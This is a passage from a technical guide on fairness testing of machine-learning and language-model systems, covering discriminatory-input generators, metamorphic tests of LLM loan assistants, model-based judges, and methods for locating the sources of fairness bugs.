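Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on networks trained on the census data, the German credit data and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. On average, 41% of ADF's distinct inputs were discriminatory, compared with 18% for Aequitas. ADF also produced far more distinct inputs, so it found about 25 times as many discriminatory ones. For gender in the census data, ADF found 47,644 discriminatory inputs and Aequitas found 2,930.

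Later generators changed how the search uses the gradient, or did without it:

- **EIDIG** (2021) measures directly how each attribute affects the model's output. It also uses momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier steps so that the search is less likely to get stuck.
- *NeuronFair* (2021) identifies the neurons most associated with bias and uses them to guide the search.
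- **ExpGA** (2022), which Chen and colleagues cover in their survey, uses an explanation method to choose promising starting points and a genetic algorithm to vary them. It does not need access to the inside of the model.
- *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so it can also test a model that a supplier offers only as an online service. EIDIG needs access to the network itself to calculate the gradient.

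### Using solvers

Another approach generates inputs by solving sets of conditions. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) describes a generator usually called SG (symbolic generation). It uses an explanation tool such as LIME to approximate the model's behaviour around one input with a small decision tree. The input's path through the tree might be "income above band 4, and at least five years in employment". SG reverses one of these conditions, for example to "less than five years", and a constraint solver finds an input that satisfies the new set. This lets SG systematically explore parts of the model that random draws might miss. When SG finds a discriminatory instance, it searches nearby inputs for more.

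According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), SG generated 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis across 12 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues later compared SG with ADF, running each for 500 seconds. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory instances, but the success rates were almost the same, 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG. ADF's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of SG because the original code was not public, so the original might have been faster.

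Verification-based tools apply a solver to the model itself, rather than to an approximation as SG does, to check whether any possible applicant would get a different decision if their sex were changed. For the small loan model above, a solver would immediately return an applicant with a score in the discriminatory range. If no such applicant existed, the solver could prove it, which sampling cannot do. But solving these constraints takes a lot of computing power, and *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023) notes that verification-based testing scales less well than search.

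### What the counts mean

Researchers usually judge a generator by how many discriminatory instances it finds, as *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) points out. This count is reasonable for comparing search methods, but it does not measure how many of a bank's customers face discrimination.

When Udeshi and colleagues tested a classifier designed to be fair in the Aequitas study, 70.32% of inputs in the fully directed search were discriminatory. By sampling the whole input space at random, they estimated the share at 3.86%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.76% to 3.95%. The first figure is high because the search was designed to stay close to discriminatory inputs it had already found. A better search method would raise this figure even if the model stayed the same.

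The 3.86% estimate is sound, but few people need the quantity it measures, because it gives equal weight to every possible combination of attributes, including combinations that hardly anyone has. The 11.27% that Themis found for the decision tree is weighted the same way, although Galhotra and colleagues describe it as a share of "individuals".

To estimate how often real applicants are affected, the bank has to sample from the applications it receives. If it changes the sex on 1,000 randomly chosen recent applications and 12 decisions change, the estimate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. Even if no decisions changed, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 600 people a year for a bank that receives 200,000 applications annually. Themis has a mode for this kind of test, in which the tester supplies realistic inputs or a description of how often each kind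 occurs. Galhotra and colleagues did not evaluate that mode, and it gives no confidence level because the result depends on how realistic the supplied inputs are.

A team can use guided search to find faults and random sampling to estimate how much they matter. If the component is stochastic, the team should also rerun every pair of inputs that the search flags before counting it. The search keeps any pair with different outputs, so it will also flag pairs that differ by chance. Such false positives are a particular risk in prompt-based tests of language models.

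### Impossible people and false alarms

The most common objection to these generators is that they produce records of people who could not exist. For example, changing only the sex in a census record that lists the person as a husband produces a female husband. The model has probably seen few or no such records in training, so its answer may be arbitrary, and such a person may never apply. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a test in which the model approves a loan to a ten-year-old.

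The search can also make inputs less realistic before anyone changes the sensitive attribute. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one step of ADF changed five attributes of a census record. It raised weekly working hours from 40 to 41, which is harmless, but it also changed the country of birth from "missing" to country number 39, because ADF treated the country codes as ordinary numbers. ADF checks that each value is within its permitted range, but not that the values make sense together.

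However, Galhotra and colleagues warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination that a wider search would reveal. If changing an unlikely applicant's sex changes a deterministic model's decision, the model uses sex, and the developers may want to know why. But the result is weak evidence that the bank has treated any real person unfairly.

One response to the objection is to try to generate more natural inputs, as Xiao and colleagues do with LIMI. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained together so that one learns to produce realistic records from random numbers. LIMI finds an approximate boundary between approvals and refusals in this space of random numbers, moves a random point onto it, and picks another point on each side. It then turns these points into records and checks them for discrimination. Compared with six earlier methods,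 LIMI found 9.42 times as many discriminatory instances on average, and they were 19.65% more natural by the paper's measures. But LIMI makes only the starting record more realistic. It still forms each pair by changing only the sensitive attribute, so it can produce unrealistic records, such as one that describes a female husband.

RULER (2022), another method in the survey by Chen and colleagues, lets the two people in a pair differ in the sensitive attribute and also slightly in non-sensitive ones. This allows more realistic comparisons, but someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, as with the distance measure in fairness through awareness.

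A third response is to change related attributes together. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) change "husband" to "wife" when they change a person's sex. They show that changing one attribute alone can miss discrimination. In their hiring example, the program receives only the applicant's years of experience and college rank (lower is better), not ethnicity. Belonging to one ethnic group adds five to the college rank. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a rank of 17 gets the job, but the same applicant with a rank of 22 does not. When Akash and colleagues changed the ethnicity and adjusted the rank to match, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants, or 7.5%.

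The example specifies exactly how ethnicity affects college rank, but a bank usually has to learn such relationships from data. *TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) first measures how closely the sensitive attribute is related to the others. If the relationship is weak, the tool changes only that attribute. If it is strong, a neural network adjusts the related attributes as well. Dahal and colleagues judged a record natural if it fitted patterns found in the data set. When only race or sex was changed, at least 99% of records remained natural in the COMPAS reoffending data, where the relationships are weak, but almost none did in an artificial data set with strong relationships.

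The rule does not always work. In the German credit data, age and sex had only weak relationships with other attributes, so the tool changed them without adjusting the others, but fewer than half of the resulting records were natural. Even when attributes are only weakly related on average, changing one alone can produce many individual records that make no sense.

Adjusting related attributes also makes the test check for something closer to counterfactual fairness than to causal fairness. Testers should therefore consider the fairness requirement, not just realism, when choosing which kind of record pair to use.

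The same problem affects comparisons between generators. Du and Chen's 2025 paper presents CausalFT, an addition to existing generators. It uses the training data to estimate a causal graph, a map of which attributes influence which others. It then picks the non-sensitive attribute that the sensitive one affects most strongly, and lets both differ within a pair. In the census data, for example, marital status strongly interacts with age. CausalFT improved the results of six generators in 1,209 of 1,296 cases (93%) across eight data sets. But a pair that differs in both age and marital status would not count as discriminatory under the usual definition, so part of the improvement may come from the broader definition.

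### Why the best generator depends on the model

Most studies compare generators on models trained under favourable conditions. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen reviewed 53 papers and found that 41 used a single fixed setting each for hyperparameters, selection bias and label bias. Hyperparameters are model settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Selection bias means that the training data over- or under-represents some groups, and label bias means that the outcomes recorded in it are unfair. The papers typically assumed that developers had already tuned the hyperparameters and removed the bias, which many teams have not done when they start testing.

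Du and Chen then varied these conditions for Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 data sets, with ten settings for each condition and 30 runs of each experiment. They measured the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory. Of the 36 combinations of generator and data set, this share was higher than under ideal conditions in 23 with label bias, 22 with selection bias, and only 15 with untuned hyperparameters. Their analysis suggests that biased data give the search clearer guidance, while poor hyperparameters weaken that guidance.

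The ranking of the generators also changed. On the German credit data, EIDIG was the best at finding discriminatory instances under ideal conditions, with an average rank of 2.2, compared with 2.6 for ADF and 2.8 for Aequitas. With label bias, EIDIG was the worst at 2.8, and the other two tied at 2.2. A team that picks the generator ranked first in a published comparison may therefore get the weakest one for its own model. It is safer to compare several on that model, using the same number of generated inputs for each, and to repeat the comparison after a major change to the training data or settings.

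## How are applications built on language models tested for fairness?

The test generators in the previous section compare outputs that a program can read easily, such as approve or refuse, but applications built on language models often answer in free text. For example, a bank's assistant might summarize each loan application for a loan officer, recommend a decision and list what to ask the applicant for. Two answers about the same applicant will rarely match word for word, and both may be good, so a tester can't treat every difference as discrimination. Comparing only the recommendations can miss discrimination, because the assistant might recommend approval for both a man and a woman but suggest asking only the woman for a guarantor.

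Testers mostly handle this with metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should relate when the tester changes an input in a known way, so it can serve as an oracle even when nobody knows the right answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 93 studies that combine the technique with language models. They call the original prompt the source input and the changed one the follow-up input. The causal fairness tests described earlier have this form because they require the same output when only the sensitive attribute changes. For free text, the tester has to replace "the same output" with a more precise criterion.

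### One relation, from prompt to verdict

Suppose the bank requires that an applicant's sex not affect what the assistant recommends or asks for. The tester takes 200 past applications and writes a source prompt for each:

> Advise the loan officer on this application. The applicant is a 41-year-old man who has worked as a technician for six years and earns €38,000 a year. He wants to borrow €12,000 over 24 months. He made one late payment last year. End with "approve" or "refuse".

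The follow-up prompt changes "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she", and nothing else. The test then has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The tester runs each version 20 times, in a new conversation each time and with the settings the bank will use. This gives 8,000 answers. One answer per version would not be enough, because chance alone made 42% of pairs disagree in the earlier example of an unbiased model.
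2. **Extraction.** A script reads the final word of each answer. A second language model records whether the answer asks for a guarantor, after the script has removed words that reveal the applicant's sex.
3. **Comparison.** For each application, the tester subtracts the share of the man's answers that ask for a guarantor from the share of the woman's, and then averages the 200 differences. The tester does the same for approvals.
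4. **Verdict.** The relation holds if the 90% confidence interval for each average lies within the tolerance, here five percentage points either way.

Suppose the assistant recommends approval one percentage point less often for women, and the differences between applications have a standard deviation of 18 points. The standard error is 18/√200, or about 1.3 points, so the interval runs from about 3 points in men's favour to 1 point in women's favour. The assistant therefore passes the test for approvals. But it asks for a guarantor in 21% of answers about women and 10% of answers about men. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for this 11-point gap runs from about 9 to 13 points, so the assistant fails.

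Before attributing a difference to the applicant's sex, the tester should run a control that rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, for example "a man aged 41", because the assistant may be sensitive to wording. The tester should also rerun the applications with the largest differences, because the average can hide those differences.

### From fixed questions to generated prompts

Earlier tools relied on templates, which are sentences with gaps for the names of groups. BiasAsker, from 2023, is a well-known example. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasAsker's 8,978 questions, which combine social groups with attributes such as laziness or dishonesty. One is "Who do you think are lazier, men or women?" Testers can judge the answer with a simple rule, because any model that picks a group has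 shown bias.

However, a model that has learned to refuse such blunt questions will pass. Salimian and colleagues altered 385 of the questions in six ways, for example by adding an opening sentence or swapping the order of the groups, and tried them on six models. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini whether gay or non-binary people were always unable to afford food, it answered "Neither". When they first described the question as purely hypothetical, it chose non-binary people. That one different answer could be chance, but the altered questions produced between 5% and 26% more biased responses than the originals.

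Other researchers replaced fixed questions with tests suited to a particular application. METAL, a 2024 framework by Hyun, Guo and Babar, applied metamorphic relations to several qualities of language models, including fairness. *A DSL for Testing LLMs for Fairness and Bias* (Morales, Clarisó and Cabot, 2024) presented LangBiTe, which generates tests from ethical requirements written by the team beforehand. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) focused on combinations of attributes, which templates often miss. It reported fault detection rates of 0.73 for GPT-4.0 and 0.69 for LLaMA 3.0. However, Srinivasan and Abdel collected only one response per prompt and gave the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another, so it is unclear how much chance affected these rates.

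### What recent studies measured

Three studies show how much the results depend on the design of the test. Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Fair*, used language models both to write the prompts and to judge the answers. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, presented the CAFFE framework. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested small models that look up documents before they answer.

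| Study | Models | Prompt pairs per model | Runs per prompt | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Arjona and colleagues, main test | 11 | 3,350 | 1 | 21–47%, depending on the model |
| Romero-Arjona and colleagues, repeat test | 11 | 134 | 10 | Measured how much verdicts varied |
| Parziale and colleagues | 3 | 54,288 | 1 | 71–99%, depending on the model and task |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 3 | 2,100 | 1 | 18–33%, depending on the model |

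The models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so these rates are not estimates for the models a team would use at the end of 2026.

In Meta-Fair, Romero-Arjona and colleagues wrote 14 metamorphic relations and applied them to gender, sexual orientation, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. The main test flagged 29% of pairs overall, with the lowest rate for OpenAI's o3-mini and the highest for Llama 3.2 (1B), the smallest model. The flag rate depended more on the relation than on the model. Prompts that asked the model to complete a sentence led to a flag 85% of the time, compared with 3% for prompts that asked for a score from 1 to 5, partly because the two scores had to differ by at least three points to be flagged. A tester could therefore change the overall figure considerably by choosing a different mix of relations.

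The repeat test used entropy to measure how much the ten verdicts on each pair varied. Entropy is 0 if all ten agree, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.52 for open questions that mentioned a group in only one of the two prompts, and 0.10 for scores. The low figure for scores is weak evidence of reliability, because a test that almost never flags anything will nearly always give the same verdict. For the open questions, many verdicts in the main test could have been different on another run, yet the main test counted a single flagged pair as biased.

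CAFFE, a framework by Parziale and colleagues, borrows the format of its test cases from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international standard for software testing. Each test case records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's version and settings, and the lowest acceptable similarity between the two answers, so another tester can see exactly what a pass means. The framework then generates prompts from 1,508 known stereotypes.

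The experiment used GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 (7B) and Mistral (7B). Each model answered each prompt once, and any pair of answers with a similarity below 0.9 counted as a fairness bug. On questions, GPT-4o mini's paired answers had an average similarity of 0.80, so a typical pair failed. The experiment didn't measure how similar two answers to the same prompt would be, so a reader can't tell how many of these failures were related to the social group.

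Parziale and colleagues report that CAFFE improves detection by up to 60% compared with earlier metamorphic testing. That figure comes from testing Llama 2 on toxic text detection, where METAL had reported a violation rate of about 0.32 and CAFFE gave 0.94, a gap of about 62 percentage points. The researchers took METAL's figure from its publication and did not run METAL on their own prompts. CAFFE also used a different rule to compare answers, so the higher rate may come from the prompts, the rule or both. On question answering, the two rates were almost the same, at about 0.92. A higher rate is an improvement only if the extra flags are correct, and the researchers did not have people check them.

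**Small models with retrieval.** In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Oliveira and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of 100 texts. They then added each of 21 demographic descriptions to every text and asked again. They ran each prompt once, with a temperature of 0.1 and a fixed seed, and counted any changed label as a violation. The label changed in 18% of pairs of original and modified texts for Mistral, 30% for Llama and 33% for Nemotron.

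They also tested the search on its own. Adding a description changed the number of toxic passages among the four retrieved in 28.5% of pairs. This is a good reason to test the search as well as the answer. But any added sentence can change the search results, and the study reports no comparison with a neutral sentence of similar length.

Race accounted for nearly half of the changes both in the retrieved passages and in the final labels, and Oliveira and colleagues concluded that retrieval was the main cause of the unfair results. The similar shares fit that explanation, but they also depend on how many of the 21 descriptions concerned race. A stronger test would be to give the model the same passages for both versions and check whether the label still changed.

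### Comparing two free-text answers

The simplest way to compare two outputs is to check whether they match exactly. This works for a recommendation, score or other field that a script can extract, but not for whole answers. When Romero-Arjona and colleagues applied METAL's exact-match rule to their own data, it classified every pair as biased because no two answers were identical.

Sentiment and tone classifiers reduce each answer to a label or score. They need little computation and can detect a colder reply to one group. The result depends on which quality the tester measures. In *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), a master's thesis, relations based on tone detected up to 2,200 violations, while those based on sentiment detected fewer than 500. Neither kind of classifier would detect that one applicant was refused and another approved if both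 replies were equally polite.

Semantic similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. Parziale and colleagues compared three such measures on the same kind of data. For GPT-4o mini, one based on which words tend to occur together flagged 75% of pairs at the 0.9 threshold, while another based on BERT, a neural language model, never flagged more than 6.3%. They chose the first because it flagged the most pairs. That is a poor reason without human labels to show which measure was right, although they do warn that different answers can both be appropriate. Similarity can also miss small differences that matter, such as when two long answers are nearly identical except that one offers a loan at 6% interest and the other at 9%.

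A second language model can act as a judge and take the content into account. Romero-Arjona and colleagues tested this by having two people label 470 tests, of which 35% turned out to be biased, and then asking nine models to judge them. For the relations that compare two answers, they also tried showing the judge only the follow-up prompt and its answer. The judges caught 83% of the biased cases on average when they saw both answers, compared with 40% when they saw one. This supports the basic idea of metamorphic testing, that a comparison is easier to judge than a single output. But only 58% of the cases they flagged were biased when they saw both answers, compared with 74% when they saw one.

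The judges also made different kinds of errors. When given both answers, Llama 3.1 (8B) caught every biased case, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. Of the cases that OpenAI's o3-mini flagged, 79% were biased, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the biased cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave the same verdict all three times it judged each case, yet 39% of its flags were wrong. Repeating a judgement therefore measures a judge's consistency but not its accuracy. A vote among three models was only slightly better than the best single judge.

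Some errors come from the judge's own biases. In one group of relations, the tester asks whether advice written for, say, a bisexual software developer would also suit any software developer. Judges often raised false alarms on these relations because they reacted to the general content and tone instead of the bias being tested. Model judges may also prefer the answer they see first, the longer answer, or text that resembles their own. The tester can swap the order of the answers and accept only verdicts that stay the same. The tester can also include pairs in which both answers come from the same prompt. If the judge calls many of these biased, its other flags are weak evidence of bias.

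Human review is the best check available, but people disagree too. In a later review of 670 flagged tests, the two reviewers initially disagreed on 66. They also read under 2% of the 36,850 pairs, because reading them all would have taken far too long. A practical compromise is to have a model judge every pair and people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pairs. The sample includes unflagged pairs because reviewing only flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed bias.

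### How many alarms are false

Romero-Arjona and colleagues report that 92% of flags in their main test were correct. This figure excludes 86 of the 670 reviewed tests because the prompt was faulty or the model gave no usable answer. Both reviewers independently called the result biased in 533 of the 670, or about 80%. A team that has to investigate every flag should expect a rate closer to 80%, since it will not know in advance which tests are invalid.

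The largest study of false alarms covers language tasks in general, not fairness specifically. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The relations failed in 18% of 561,267 test executions. The researchers examined 967 of these failures by hand and judged 38% to be false alarms. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 38% is an average across those combinations, not the share of all failures that were false alarms.

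Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One relation introduces a spelling mistake, which should not change the answer, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers, for example when the similarity measure failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. The comparison caused no false alarms in a task where the model had to choose one of three labels, which suggests that fairness testers should ask for structured answers where the application allows it.

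Cho and colleagues also reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed all ten times, although 62% failed at least six. Repetition therefore shows which failures are due to chance, but it doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Among the failures they had examined by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in every run. The share was 46% for false alarms caused by a faulty change in the input, because the same bad prompt tends to cause the same failure each time.

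A judge's accuracy on a research data set may also not carry over to a real application. The fairer the application, the larger the share of the judge's flags that will be false. Suppose a judge catches 67% of biased pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 350 of 1,000 pairs are biased, it raises about 235 correct flags and 65 false ones, so 78% of its flags are correct. If only 50 are biased, it raises about 34 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 26% are correct.

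Metamorphic tests also miss errors that affect both versions equally. In about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong. Similarly, an assistant that gives men and women equally bad advice about loans would pass a test that compares the two.

### When answers should differ

Some paired test prompts differ in ways that should change the answer. Romero-Arjona and colleagues found generated tests that added "from a Taoist perspective" to a question about personal development, and others with requests to rank religious texts from a Christian and then a Jewish perspective. A model that ignored these details would give a worse answer. Some of the prompts in CAFFE have the same problem. One pair is about how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men and of straight men, and a good answer about gay men might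 well discuss things that do not belong in an answer about straight men.

By contrast, when someone asks for the top three skills of a television presenter, the presenter's gender should make no difference to the answer. If the model adds grooming only when the presenter is a woman, it is relying on a stereotype. One model in the study also did this when it suggested fiction writing and outdoor photography as hobbies for William, but cooking and baking for Isabella.

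The tester can usually separate these cases by asking whether the attribute changes what the person needs. A customer who uses a wheelchair may need to know which bank branches have step-free access, so giving every customer an identical answer could be unfair. But using a wheelchair should not affect the interest rate or how carefully the assistant explains the loan. A different pronoun or synonym is harmless if the advice stays the same.

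Before the test, it is best for the team to list, for each type of request, what must stay equal across groups, such as the recommendation, the documents requested, the accuracy and the level of help, and what may vary. The judge then checks the answers against that list, which is easier than deciding whether two texts show "bias". People who know the groups concerned should help write the list, because a tester may mistake a stereotype for a real need.

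### Testing the whole application

Most of these studies tested a model with a single prompt. For example, Parziale and colleagues started every test with an empty conversation, and describe their framework as testing the model independently of the surrounding software. In a finished application, several other things also determine what the user sees.

The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before each user's message. In experiments by Salimian and colleagues, one added sentence made some models answer questions they had previously refused. The bank should therefore test with the exact system prompt it will deploy, and repeat the test whenever the prompt is edited, as it would after a code change.

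If the application retrieves documents, the tester can run each pair in two ways. Using the same documents for both versions shows how the model treats the applicants when it has the same information about each. Letting the application search normally shows what applicants would experience. The test record should include the retrieved passages and the date of the document collection, because a new document can change the result even if the model and prompt stay the same.

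When an application remembers earlier messages, testers need to test whole conversations rather than single prompts. For example, an applicant might mention her husband in her first message and ask about a loan in her fifth. The tester can write a fixed script for the applicant and change only the detail that reveals her sex, but the script may stop making sense if the assistant asks an unexpected question. A second model can play the applicant instead, which keeps the conversation natural but adds another source of random variation. In either case, the tester has to clear any stored memory between runs, or information from one conversation could affect the next.

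Some assistants can also use tools, for example to query a credit database, calculate a repayment or send a case to a human reviewer. A fairness test should compare these actions as well as the text, because the assistant might write equally friendly replies to two applicants but send only one of them for extra identity checks. Actions are often easier to compare than prose, because the application records which tool the model used and with what values. The tester should use copies of the tools so that tests don't send real letters or add records to anyone's credit file.

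### When the provider changes the model

When a bank rents a model through an online service, the provider may replace the model without changing its name. If the provider offers a fixed, dated version, the bank should use it and record the version with the test result. The bank also needs a set of test pairs to rerun regularly, because the provider might change other parts of the service without notice.

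Cho and colleagues suggest automatically checking whether the failure rate rises significantly after a change. Metamorphic tests suit this check because a badly written pair is likely to cause a false alarm both before and after the change, which makes a rise in the rate easier to interpret than the rate itself. Suppose the judge flagged 32 of the bank's 400 stored pairs in May and 52 in June, with 44 newly flagged and 24 no longer flagged. If the assistant had not changed, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the bank should look at the new failures.

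The judge can change too, if it is also a rented model. The bank should keep a set of old answers that people have labelled and have the judge reassess them each time. If its verdicts on those answers have shifted, the higher failure rate in June may reflect a change in the judge more than a change in the assistant.

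## Where in a system do fairness bugs arise, and how are they located?

A failed fairness test shows that a system breaks its requirement, but not which part is at fault. Suppose the loan system approves 90% of creditworthy men and 81% of creditworthy women, a gap of nine percentage points when the tolerance is five. The tester can look for the cause by replacing one part of the system at a time and measuring the gap again on the same test applicants:

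| What the tester replaces | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points |
| The random seed, in ten new trainings | 8 to 10 points |
| The version of the machine-learning library | 9 points |
| The approval threshold, moved slightly up and down | 8 to 10 points |
| The stored employment histories, retyped from applicants' documents | 2 points |

Retyping the employment histories removes most of the gap, so the tester should look at how the system stores them. For example, the database might keep only the current job and lose the earlier years of anyone who changed employer after parental leave. If no single replacement helps, two faults may be hiding each other, so the tester has to try several replacements together.

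### Faults in the training data

Chen and colleagues divide bias in training data into feature bias, label bias and selection bias.

Feature bias occurs when a feature is related closely enough to a sensitive attribute to act as a proxy for it. In an example from their survey, Amazon's same-day delivery service disadvantaged neighbourhoods with many Black residents in 2016. The model used ZIP codes, which were strongly correlated with race, though it did not use race itself. A tester can look for such features in the loan data by checking how well each feature predicts an applicant's sex or race. A strong correlation is only a reason for suspicion, because the model may give that feature little weight. The tester therefore retrains the model without the feature and checks whether the gap shrinks.

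In a study covered by the survey, Chakraborty and colleagues looked for label bias by splitting the data by group, training one model on each part, and having both models predict every record. If the models disagreed about a person, the researchers treated that person's label as suspect and removed the record. But the models may also disagree because one group is small and its model is unreliable, or because income predicts repayment differently in the two groups. A bank could check the suspect labels by asking loan officers to reassess those files with names and sex hidden.

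Selection bias comes from how the records were collected. The COMPAS data on reoffending, for instance, come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so they reflect how the police worked there. Researchers test for selection bias by comparing the number of records and the rate of favourable outcomes across groups, but they disagree about whether the numbers or the rates should be equal. For the bank, it is more useful to compare the training data with current applicants. If the data contain too few older applicants, the tester can resample the data to match the current mix, retrain the model, and measure the gap again.

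### Removing the biased part of a feature

Deleting a biased feature also deletes whatever useful information it holds. Yanhui Li and colleagues tried to keep that information with a method called LTDD (linear-regression based training data debugging), which they presented in *Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software* (2022). Suppose that men in the bank's data have an average of eight years in employment and women five. LTDD then works as follows:

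1. It fits a line that predicts years in employment from sex. Here the prediction is five years for a woman and three more for a man.
2. It tests whether the three-year difference could be due to chance. If so, it leaves the feature alone.
3. Otherwise, it subtracts the prediction from each person's actual figure. A woman with seven years gets 7 − 5 = 2, and a man with seven years gets 7 − 8 = −1.
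4. The bank trains the model on the adjusted figures and adjusts each new application in the same way.

The second step locates the fault by identifying which features depend on sex and measuring how strongly. Li and colleagues tested LTDD on nine data sets with three types of classifier. LTDD improved fairness more than four other methods did, with a smaller or similar loss of performance.

After the repair, a man and a woman who both have seven years in employment have different values, so changing only the sex on an application can change the decision. A group fairness test would not reveal this, but the repaired system could fail a causal fairness test that the old one passed. The bank also has to know each applicant's sex when it makes the decision. LTDD removes only the difference in averages, so the groups may still differ in other ways.

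Pham, Do and colleagues (2024), in *FAIREDU*, point out that LTDD handles one sensitive attribute at a time and may make the system less fair for others. Their version predicts each feature from all the sensitive attributes together. They report that it improved fairness across several attributes on educational data, with little loss of accuracy. They also say that it handles combinations of attributes, but its formula has a separate term for each attribute and none for combinations. Suppose four groups of equal size have these average years in employment: seven for Black men, three for Black women, three for white men and seven for white women. The average is five for each sex and each race, so the method would remove nothing. A team that uses it should still test the combined groups directly.

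### Faults in the training program

Training programs usually clean the data first, and this step can introduce bias. The bank's program might drop every record with a gap in the employment history, which would remove more women than men. To test such steps, Biswas and Rajan changed one at a time and kept the rest of the program the same. Chen and colleagues report that some common cleaning methods introduced fairness bugs and others improved fairness.

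The program's settings matter too. Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, built a tool called Parfait-ML that searches for settings that make a model more or less fair. Its main version has four steps:

1. It trains a model with the default settings and measures accuracy and fairness.
2. It picks a combination of settings it has already tried, changes one of them, and trains and measures again.
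3. It keeps the new combination if no earlier one was both more accurate and fairer, or both more accurate and less fair. Results count only if accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the default.
4. When time runs out, usually after four hours, it groups the combinations by accuracy and fairness. It then fits a small decision tree that shows which settings separate the groups.

The tool looks for unfair settings as well as fair ones because the contrast between them shows which setting is responsible.

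Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested five algorithms from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, on six tasks from four data sets. One was the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Across different settings, its accuracy at predicting income from census data stayed between 83% and 85.7%, but the difference in true positive rates between women and men ranged from 4.8 to 32.3 percentage points. A team that chose settings by accuracy alone could have got almost any difference in that range.

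For random forests, the explanations nearly always included the same two settings. One limits how many features the algorithm considers at each split, and it appeared in 170 of 180 explanatory trees, across all four data sets. Stricter limits tended to increase bias. The other sets the minimum share of the data that must reach the end of each branch, which may harm small groups by merging them with larger ones. For support vector machines, no setting had such a consistent effect, so a setting that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

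### Faults in the model's decisions

A test generator may find thousands of discriminatory instances, too many for a developer to read one by one. Akash and colleagues, whose *Fairness Invariants* paper changes related attributes together, built a tool called Remi that summarises them as rules:

1. It creates a counterpart for each person by changing the sensitive attribute and anything that depends on it, then runs the program on both.
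2. It labels each pair according to whether the two decisions match.
3. It trains a decision tree to predict this label from the person's other features.
4. It turns the branches where most pairs disagree into rules.
5. When a new applicant matches a rule, it withholds the automatic decision and sends the case to a person.

One test ran data on 6,908 people from the COMPAS dataset through a short program that predicts reoffending. Changing each person's sex changed 206 predictions. Remi produced a single rule that covered all 206: age 20 or under, with at most three prior offences. This rule matched the condition in the program's code that caused the discrimination.

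Akash and colleagues tested six such programs, whose logic they could read and compare with the rules. Withholding decisions reduced the number of discriminatory instances to zero in four programs and from 2,250 to 2 in another. In the sixth, the number fell only from 3,286 to 1,338. That program makes its decisions partly at random, so some pairs get different decisions by chance, and no rule about the applicants can predict which ones. A team testing a program with a stochastic component should therefore rerun the pairs before looking for rules.

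The rules also catch people who were not at risk. In the hiring program, where discriminatory instances fell from 2,250 to 2, Remi also withheld decisions from 2,670 applicants whose pairs had matched. In total, it would send about one applicant in six to a human reviewer. An employer would then have to test the reviewers' decisions for fairness too, and check whether the delay falls mainly on one group.

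The results for neural networks were weaker. For inputs found by the random generator Themis, Remi reduced the number of discriminatory instances by 42% to 56% on 12 networks trained on census data, and by 61% to 69% on eight trained on bank marketing data. The reported reduction was as high as 95% for other generators, but the higher percentages mostly reflect larger starting numbers. On the census networks, the starting number ranged from about 7,000 to 74,000, but roughly 4,000 instances remained on each network whichever generator supplied the inputs.

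### Faults in libraries and surrounding software

A library can cause a fairness bug if, for example, an update changes a default setting or a routine ignores the extra weight a developer gave to a small group. To isolate the fault, a tester trains the model on the same data with two versions of the library, or with two different libraries, using several random seeds for each.

The software around the model needs other tests:

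- **Forms.** An application form might reject surnames that contain an apostrophe. The tester submits the same application under different names and checks whether each one goes through.
- **Storage.** The tester compares what applicants submitted with what the database holds, field by field, and counts the errors in each group.
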